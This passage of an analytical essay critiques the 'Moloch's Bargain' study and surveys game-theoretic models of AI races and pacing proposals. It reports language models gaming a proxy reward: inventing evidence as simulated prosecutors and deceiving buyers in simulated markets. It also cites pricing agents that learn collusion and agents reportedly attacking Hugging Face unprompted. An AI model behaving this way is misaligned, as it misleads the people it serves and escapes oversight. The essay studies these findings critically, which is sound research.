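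The abstract pairs some of these numbers wrongly. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% increase with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on winners only and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric. Correcting the pairings would not always make the results look milder, since Llama's election disinformation rose by more than Qwen's. Only the sentence on social media takes its numbers from a single run. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same figures.

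The abstract also reports gains and harms in different units. The "6.3%" means that Llama won 56.3 per cent of contests, 6.3 points more than an even split, whereas each harm is a percentage change from a low starting rate. Measured the same way as the harms, Llama's gain with text feedback was 27 per cent more sales than its untrained opponent, while its misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent. El and Zou call the increases in harm disproportionate to the gains, which isn't true of this run but is true of Qwen's social media posts, which won 35 per cent more contests while disinformation nearly tripled.

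Some of the changes are also small enough to be due to chance. The share of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, but three measurements of the untrained model ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent. Qwen's rise on social media is much clearer, because its three scores were all below 1.8 per cent before training and all above 4.6 per cent afterwards.

Even so, a reader of the blog Language Log was right to mock the "spurious precision" of the 188.6 per cent rise. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. Qwen trained with text feedback again scored 4.79 per cent, but the untrained Qwen scored 2.70 per cent instead of 1.66, so the rise was 77 per cent. The model's instructions did not describe its audience, so the untrained model's two scores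 probably differ because of sampling or the judge. With the second audience, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that these last two harms depend on the audience.

The researchers also checked gpt-4o's judgements by hand on 100 examples. It mostly agreed with the human labels, though it missed four of ten cases of unsafe encouragement. Ten clean examples per test are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 per cent, which is as high as many of the rates in the table.

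### Whether the deception bought anything

The word "bargain" in the title implies that the models traded honesty for success, but several of the results don't fit that description. Qwen's largest rise in misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales, and Llama won more likes with less disinformation.

Even where performance and deception both rose, deception can explain only part of the gain. Llama with text feedback won 5.9 points more than an even share of sales, while its rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points. If every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, deception would account for about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation attributes at most two-fifths of the gain to deception. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or vague puffery, such as "high-quality materials",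 that the tests might not catch.

El and Zou also had 38 paid participants compare pitches from the trained and untrained models for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that practising on film characters can make a model better at selling to real customers. The statistical test overstates the certainty, however, because it treats all the choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have misrepresented the product, so the participants' choices are very little evidence of whether deception sells.

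"Side effect" would therefore describe most of these results better than "bargain". A side effect can still be serious, especially since the models had instructions to stick to the facts.

### The missing rival

In Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the linguist Mark Liberman wondered why the bargain was with Moloch rather than Baal or the golden calf, until he traced the name to Alexander through the bibliography. He thinks the name suits the study because the evolutionary forces in Alexander's essay apply to AI agents in exactly the same way as to people. That may be true, but no other agent put pressure on these models during training. Each model learned from an audience's choice between two of its own texts, so a company with no competitors could run the same training and get the same model.

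The study is therefore mainly about proxy optimisation, with the audience's approval as the proxy for honest and useful writing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, cites earlier work in which the gap between a proxy and the true goal grew predictably as training optimised the proxy more strongly, an effect that does not require a rival.

A later experiment shows this more clearly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The models' reward came almost entirely from raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt, and there was no defence lawyer. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six during 100 training steps, even though each case came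 with a fixed list of evidence.

Fabrication seemed to help persuade jurors in this courtroom. After allowing for the strength of each case, Wei and colleagues found that false claims were among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror. Logical argument was also associated with success, and the training rewarded both in the same way. The best remedy they found was to correct the training by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, some honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones.

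Adding more competitors doesn't necessarily create a trap either. In Gao, Su and colleagues' *CHASE* (2026), many simulated web authors rewrote their pages over 20 rounds to get a higher ranking from a language model. In all six subject areas, the features that the ranker favoured became a poorer guide to independently judged quality. In the three areas where Gao and colleagues also tested random changes as a control, those changes produced a smaller decline or none. But the simulated authors responded only to the ranker, not to what other authors might do, and the average quality of the pages barely changed in several areas.

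### What the market argument gets right

El and Zou's results support part of their warning about a race to the bottom. They tested the trained models against the untrained ones, and the two trained versions against each other. Llama trained on winning pitches won 56.3 per cent of sales contests against the untrained model but only 49.5 per cent against the version trained with text feedback. If every company trained its model this way, they could all end up with the market share they started with, while customers read more misleading pitches.

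For this to be a multipolar trap, the companies must lose something too, perhaps through lawsuits or lost trust, but the experiment includes neither.

When El and Zou tried to train gpt-4o-mini on campaign speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though it allowed the same training for sales and social media. A supplier used by many competitors can hold them all to the same rule, rather like the King of the Lake, but anyone who dislikes the rule can download Qwen or Llama instead.

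### Experiments with actual competitors

An experiment on a real trap would train at least two models against each other, with customers choosing between them, and train a control group the same way without a rival. If honesty fell equally in both groups, competition would not be the cause. The competitors would also have to lose something when they all deceived, and the experimenters would need to test whether a rule binding all of them restored honesty. No direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several studies have some of these features, but none yet has all of them.

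Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and could read their rivals' listings. Models with a distinctive product fabricated very little, but fabrication rose sharply when several merchants sold the same goods. This is the best evidence so far that the presence of rivals itself increases fabrication. Asking the models to be honest hardly helped, and fabrication rates stayed between 63 and 80 per cent when the prompt included competitive pressure. Customer complaints that lowered a merchant's reputation, and so its sales, also had little effect alone. Fabrication fell substantially when the model also received a note after its score dropped, asking it to reconsider what it had been doing. But Yang and colleagues prompted their merchants rather than training them, and did not test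 whether the merchants would all have earned more by agreeing to be honest.

Competition can also weaken a safeguard. The simulated sellers in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) faced higher fees, debt or a price war. Where only reputation restrained them, they deceived buyers about equally often under all three pressures. When the market also had warrants, a form of guarantee, deception almost disappeared under fees and debt but was about as common as before in a price war.

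But sellers may escape their own trap at their customers' expense. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained a language model to set prices against different kinds of rival. In four of nine runs, training against a rival that cheated produced an agent that kept prices high and punished undercutting. An economist would call this a failure of competition, which is nearly the opposite of what El and Zou fear.

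The nearest match to the fish farms is *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). Four language models share a reserve of electricity that refills if they use it moderately and deteriorates if they take too much. Each model's goal is to keep its own power on, so a model that helps to drain the reserve also endangers its own supply. The result, according to the subtitle, was "self-defeating over-appropriation". In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied a security dilemma, in which one country's defences look like a threat to the others. Conflict became more likely with more players and less likely when they could talk, and cooperation always unravelled when the players knew which round would be last. Game theory predicts this, but the models may partly be repeating the game theory they were trained on.

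Some theoretical work suggests that competition can also help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who consults several AI systems, each with different faults. If some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to what the user wants, competition can benefit the user nearly as much as a single well-aligned system would. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. The condition is plausible when providers err in opposite directions, for example when one adviser profits from expensive treatments and another from cheap ones. It fails when they all gain from the same fault. For example, if every account that posts about a bombing gets more likes for reporting a higher death toll, no weighted average of their aims favours the correct number.

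## The AI race as a prisoner's dilemma

People who say that AI companies, or the United States and China, are in a race usually mean that neither side can risk slowing down first. The standard model of this predicament is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told in 1950. Two suspects each confess to get a shorter sentence, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. Alexander's polluting fish farms are the same game with a thousand players.

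Some races are more like a stag hunt, a game named after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare, a smaller but surer meal. In the version game theorists use, each hunter does best by staying if they expect the others to stay, and by leaving otherwise.

Everybody can end up racing in either game, so observing a race isn't enough to tell which game the racers are in. The difference matters because a remedy for one may not work in the other.

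### One set of payoffs, two games

Suppose two AI developers must each choose whether to race or pace themselves, which means holding back new systems until safety work has caught up. The payoffs here are invented. If both pace, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of getting the 10, or 5 on average. But if either races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, in which case neither gets a prize and each loses 20.

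A lone racer can therefore expect 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which comes to 10 − 30*p*. The same sum for the other cases gives this table:

| What happens | Expected payoff | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A developer races alone | 10 − 30*p* | 8.5 | 1 |
| A developer paces while its rival races | −20*p* | −1 | −6 |
| Both race | 5 − 25*p* | 3.75 | −2.5 |

At 5 per cent, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. If the rival paces, a developer gets 8.5 by racing and 6 by pacing. If the rival races, it gets 3.75 by racing and −1 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers race and get 3.75 each when they could have had 6 each by pacing.

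At a 30 per cent risk, a developer that races against a careful rival can expect only 1, compared with 6 if it is careful too, so it does better to be careful. If the rival is racing, it still does better to race, because it loses 2.5 instead of 6. The game is then a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens where 10 − 30*p* equals 6, at a risk of about 13 per cent. People who agree on the prizes and on who is competing can therefore still disagree about which game the developers are in, because they disagree about the risk.

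In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would gain by breaking a promise to pace even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so somebody has to enforce the promise. At 5 per cent risk, a fine of more than 2.5 would stop a developer from racing while its rival paces, but the fine would have to exceed 4.75 to make it pace while its rival races.

In the stag hunt, developers can cooperate without the threat of a fine, but each needs assurance, meaning good reason to expect that the other will pace. At 30 per cent risk, a developer should pace if it thinks its rival is more than about 41 per cent likely to do so. At 15 per cent risk, that threshold rises to about 89 per cent. When the risk is just above the level at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, cooperation is therefore possible, but a fairly small doubt about the rival would end it.

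These results assume that the developers choose once and at the same time, that each must either race or pace, with nothing in between, and that pacing removes the danger entirely. They also assume that both developers believe the same *p*, which is perhaps the least realistic assumption. If one developer believes the risk is 5 per cent, it will race whatever its rival does. A rival that believes the risk is 30 per cent, and knows this, will then race as well, because by its own estimate it would lose 6 by pacing and 2.5 by racing. Assurance can't help the second developer, since it is right that the first will race. It could try to change the first developer's mind about the danger, or ask a government to restrain them both.

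### The model in *Racing to the precipice*

A real developer can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a model in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. It works as follows:

1. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which the model draws at random between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
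3. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out safe. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.
4. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and for a team with enmity 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.
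5. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the next, both know it, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That gives it a nearly 30 per cent chance of building a safe AI, which it prefers to a rival's victory, since that is worth nothing to it. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay ahead is its lead divided by the enmity. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4, because a rival's safe victory would be worth something to the runner-up, giving it less reason to overtake.

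If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety in equilibrium. That level is the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, capped at 1. With a maximum capability of 1, these rules give the following chances of disaster. The last column assumes that the leader is as careful as it can be without losing the race.

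| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the danger because they usually shrink the leader's lead over the runner-up, which leaves the winner less room for precautions. Enmity raises the danger because teams that hate losing will accept a higher risk of disaster to avoid it. Armstrong and colleagues found that both effects are strongest when taking risks matters more than skill. If teams differ widely in ability, the leader is further ahead and can be more careful.

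They were surprised that information about the teams' capabilities also increased the danger. A team that doesn't know its position in the race can't tell whether skipping a test would change the result, so it may not think the risk worth taking. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to sacrifice to win. This finding concerns only knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't count against having inspectors check a rival's precautions.

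The model's weakest point is that it gives disaster a payoff of 0, the lowest possible, and a team with full enmity also gets 0 if its rival succeeds. Such a team would rather take a 1 per cent chance of winning safely and a 99 per cent chance of disaster than let a careful rival win. Some governments may feel that way about each other, but it is hard to believe that most company executives do, since they would die in the disaster too. In the payoff example, fear of catastrophe turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *Racing to the precipice* gives that fear little weight, so it probably makes the race look harder to escape than it is.

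### When the prize may not be worth winning

The usual case for racing is that otherwise someone less careful will build superintelligent AI first. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, describes this as a plan to build machines that seize control of the world even earlier than the dangerous ones would, but without destroying it. She thought people should at least consider not building such machines while nobody knows how dangerous they would be.

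In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an article for Time, Grace (2023) challenges the comparison with an arms race. One side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but she argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far bank. They could all reach it by walking carefully, but each is tempted to sprint because somebody clumsier might sprint first.

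Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 with *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). She admits that it sounds odd to deny there is a race when the companies are going fast and call it one themselves, like pointing at chess champions in the middle of aggressive games and saying that this isn't a tournament. She argues that going fast may not be good for the people doing it, even if they are completely selfish.

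*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that each side in a nuclear arms race is better off building weapons whatever the other side does, but denies that the same is true of AI.

If the danger is high, Grace and the post are right that a developer does better to hold back when its rivals do. Their argument is weaker when its rivals are already racing. In the table above, a developer in that position always does better to race, even at 30 per cent risk, because the example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. On thin ice, though, every extra runner makes the ice more likely to break. If one racer brings a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and two bring 50 per cent, joining the race gives an expected payoff of −7.5, and staying out gives −6. With these payoffs, staying out is better whenever the second racer pushes the risk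 above 44 per cent. A selfish developer would then hold back whatever its rival did, so it would need neither a fine nor an assurance.

A crux of the dispute is therefore how much danger one more racer adds. A developer that thinks it is more careful than the others will say it adds very little, and may even say it makes the race safer by winning. But every developer can think this about itself, and they can't all be more careful than the rest.

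Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply a similar argument to governments. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose everything would have reason to attack before the American system was ready. Haste would make people more likely to lose control of the system. And a government that won would hold so much power that liberal democracy might not survive at home. They conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, and could cooperate.

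Under the payoffs above, adding their three dangers together can change which game a government is in. A government that puts the risk of losing control at only 5 per cent might think it is in a prisoner's dilemma. But if racing also brings a 10 per cent risk of an equally bad war, the combined risk is 14.5 per cent, and the government is in a stag hunt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes one way such a war might start, arguing that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

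Katzke and Futerman's conclusion applies only to governments that see the danger as they do. A president could believe that superintelligence would be decisive, trust American engineers to control it, and expect China not to risk a war. For him, the risk would still be too low to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Even if every government does see the danger, a stag hunt has two stable outcomes: all of them hold back, or all of them race. If each expects the others to race, racing is rational.

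### Whether talk of a race can start one

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety or countries coming into conflict, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. They warn that the description could help bring a race about, and they look for other ways of talking about AI that would encourage cooperation.

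The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent and a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back. The government should hold back too, because that chance is above the 41 per cent needed to make restraint the better choice. If a year of speeches about the race lowers its estimate of that chance to 30 per cent, it should race, even though the technology and the prizes have not changed. The rival sees this and races as well, so the speeches have helped cause the race they described.

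The warning about the speeches is much weaker in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side already does better by racing, whatever the other side does, so the speeches can't make racing more rational unless they also persuade people that winning is worth more than they had thought.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh largely accept that the rivalry is real, whatever anyone calls it. They describe companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But rivalry alone doesn't make a race. Car makers have competed for more than a century without anyone winning for good. The word "race" adds the idea that someone will win and the competition will then be over. That may be true of superintelligence, if the first one gives its owner a lead that nobody can close, but this is the claim in dispute, and people who use the word often take it for granted. ÓhÉigeartaigh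 still rejects the idea, and titled a 2026 chapter on the AI race "The most dangerous fiction".

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter on pacing the "frontier", the most capable AI systems of the day. Such a letter can provide some assurance, because outsiders learn from it that some of the people doing the work would accept a slower pace. But it can't show what their employers would do, since the signatories don't decide when a company trains its next model.

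Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Both reasons concern the size of *p*. With the payoffs above, somebody whose estimate of *p* rose from 5 to 15 per cent would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and would be willing to slow down if others did.

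He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators can report what they find but can't punish anybody, so they are a remedy for a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma they would only document the cheating, unless a court or regulator acted on their reports. The commitment doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if it knew its rivals were slowing down, because letting evaluators in is different from delaying a model.

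Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's pledge is what one would expect from a hunter who sees another staying at his post. However, a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same pledge to avoid looking careless, as long as admitting evaluators hurt it much less than a delay would. By the end of November, the companies had let evaluators in but had stopped short of full employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect, the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These limits should make the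 evaluators' reports less reassuring to rivals.

The US and Chinese governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

Taken at face value, Trump's remark fits neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Suppose winning is worth 20 instead of 10 and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If both sides race, each can expect 8.5, which is more than the 6 they would get by pacing. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Neither side wants an agreement, so neither enforcement nor assurance would help. But a leader may talk this way to get better terms, and within weeks the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting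 AI incidents.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could provide assurance if the audits are credible. The signatures are not evidence of whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because companies in one would also willingly sign a promise that nobody will enforce.

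The companies' later actions are somewhat more informative. OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on their safety, and later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a website hostile to Amodei's plan. This looks like one developer pacing while another races, but Google's timetable alone doesn't show that it cut corners. The accord didn't limit releases, and a company can release models quickly and still test them properly.

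### Two plans on the same day

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal, and the two fit different games.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law based on five principles, which are listed in Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Leading developers would assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training or use. Every leading company would have to accept embedded evaluators. For 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a model much more capable than its predecessors to help develop the next ones, except in safety work. An agency would set capability thresholds that developers could cross only if their safety had improved to match. Amodei wants all this to be compulsory because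 he thinks a single company that refused to comply could endanger everybody. He therefore treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, or at least as a stag hunt in which one hunter doesn't believe in the danger.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. OpenAI complains that it has to make decisions about safety without knowing what standards its rivals follow, which is nearly a textbook assurance problem, or stag hunt. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan includes no verifier and no penalty for breaking the limits. In a stag hunt, companies might not need a penalty, but they would need a verifier, because without one they would know hardly more about their rivals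 than before.

OpenAI would measure the limits partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and has promised to publish its own figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check them. If *Racing to the precipice* is right about information, publishing scores that everybody trusted would be safe only if the limits held, because each company could work out from them how far behind it was and how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead.

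Anthropic has also taken steps alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

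In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer that expects its rivals to race should race too, so the six-week delay needs explaining. Anthropic may think that its own haste would add a lot to the danger, as on Grace's thin ice, or it may have needed the time anyway to secure its systems. Caution may also benefit the company. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company known for a responsible practice attracts better staff and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If this works, it raises the payoff for pacing, which would help even in a prisoner's dilemma and without a regulator. Amodei admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi answers that Anthropic is then running both races and drawing others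 into both, which is a bad trade-off for anyone who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still inadequate.

Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself and asks Congress to impose a wait of two or three months on everyone. A company would do this if it were willing to accept a long delay that also applied to its rivals, but it would also do this if it wanted credit for a small concession.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the ban would remove American companies' reward for winning the race, but like Amodei's law, it wouldn't bind anyone in China.

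### The objection that pacing helps China

This objection is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete pause, which he thinks would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can give up its lead for the sake of safety and, if enmity is high, not much more than that. But in his first essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. If China kept up its present speed, a delay that long would erase the American lead and could put China ahead.

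He has two ways to close the gap. One is to lengthen the lead by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting better against theft, and stopping rivals from training their systems on the outputs of American models. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying, they would also slow down when the Americans did. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and doesn't find the objection very strong. The other is to reach an understanding with China.

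These two approaches interfere with each other. An understanding requires China to believe that the United States will hold back, and export controls look like the policy of a country that intends to win. The Global Times read them roughly that way. Mutual hostility also makes assurance harder to achieve. If each side in the stag hunt above scored a victory by the other at −5 instead of 0, it would have to be 51 per cent sure of the other's restraint, up from 41, before holding back itself. But a China that has fallen further behind might be more willing to agree to limits, and events up to the start of December do not show which effect is larger.

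### The objection that pacing is a cartel

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argues that Amodei wants rules that would favour his own company. It points out that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and alleges that the outside auditors would come from a movement with financial and personal ties to the firm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He also observes that Amodei, who wants to slow the race, currently leads it, a lead that equal limits on every company would tend to preserve.

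The prisoner's dilemma includes only the players' payoffs, so it can't show whether their cooperation is good for everyone else. In Tucker's story the suspects cooperate by staying silent, and if they are guilty, the public is better off when they fail to cooperate. Companies that fix prices at their customers' expense face the same payoffs as fish farmers who agree to run their filters. The payoff of 6 for each developer that slows down leaves out both the patient who waits longer for a new drug and the billions of people who would be spared a catastrophe.

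The details of a proposal are a better guide to whether it would serve a cartel. Amodei's proposed law has features that a cartel would usually oppose. It would apply only to the leading developers, so a small company would be exempt until it caught up with them. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, and states could pass stricter laws. But Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that firms with large legal teams would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers, and he complains that Amodei has no plan for overseeing the regulators. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Officials who gave that support could require auditors to have no ties to the companies they inspect.

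## Superintelligence compared with nuclear weapons

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Others have since used the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue that a government should build superintelligence first, track advanced chips, inspect data centres or even threaten to bomb them. These proposals rely on four separate comparisons, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

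| What people compare | Nuclear case | AI case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scale | A war that kills billions | A loss of control that kills everybody | A warhead has no goals |
| A crash state programme | The US Army builds the atomic bomb | A government builds superintelligence | Private firms lead AI development |
| A scarce input | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Chips have mainly civilian uses, and software copies cheaply |
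| Deterrence | A threat to retaliate | A threat to sabotage | Sabotage comes before any attack |

### How bad it could be

The signatories of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk ranked the danger from AI alongside nuclear war, but they didn't argue that the two work alike. There is much more evidence for the danger from nuclear weapons. Governments had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima before they negotiated over them. Nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything, so the ranking depends on the argument that people could lose control of one. The comparison alone gives someone who rejects that argument no reason to reconsider.

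A warhead stays where it is until somebody launches it, deliberately or by mistake. If Premise 1 of the basic argument is right, a superintelligence could also act against the government that built it, which is why Grace thinks even selfish developers have reason to go slowly.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The original project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and clearly succeeded when it exploded a test bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Army ran it and had no commercial competitors. Private companies lead AI development and sell to millions of customers, so a government that wanted its own project would have to take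 those companies over, hire them or compete with them for staff.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share Katzke and Futerman's worry that a rival might attack such a project before it was finished. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They point out that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which China could see from space and would have ways to attack. Germany, by contrast, had no means of bombing the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos.

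### Chips as uranium

The comparison between chips and uranium is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard advanced AI chips somewhat as they guard enriched uranium, by tracking them and preventing smuggling. Uranium ore is fairly common, but turning it into bomb material takes an enrichment plant, which few countries have. Similarly, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML.

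However, the intended use of uranium is easier to identify than that of an AI chip. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, whereas weapons designers want about 90 per cent, so inspectors can learn a lot about its purpose by measuring the enrichment. The same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions and later to train a dangerous system.

Trained software is also much easier to steal than a bomb. Someone who stole a bomb design would still need uranium, but running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Running millions of copies would still take many chips, so controls on chips would limit what the thief could do.

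Physics sets a minimum on the amount of uranium a bomb needs, but no similar minimum is known for the computing power needed to train an AI system. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. A government that restricts chips can therefore delay the spread of a given capability, but it probably can't prevent it.

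### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

Nuclear deterrence between great powers depends on mutual assured destruction (MAD). Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 95 per cent of the other's. The victim would still have 50, enough to ruin the attacker's largest cities, so neither country gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. Strategists call the surviving force a secure second strike, and submarines usually provide it. MAD requires that each country's weapons can survive an attack and that its cities remain vulnerable to one, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

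Hendrycks and colleagues call their own proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival.
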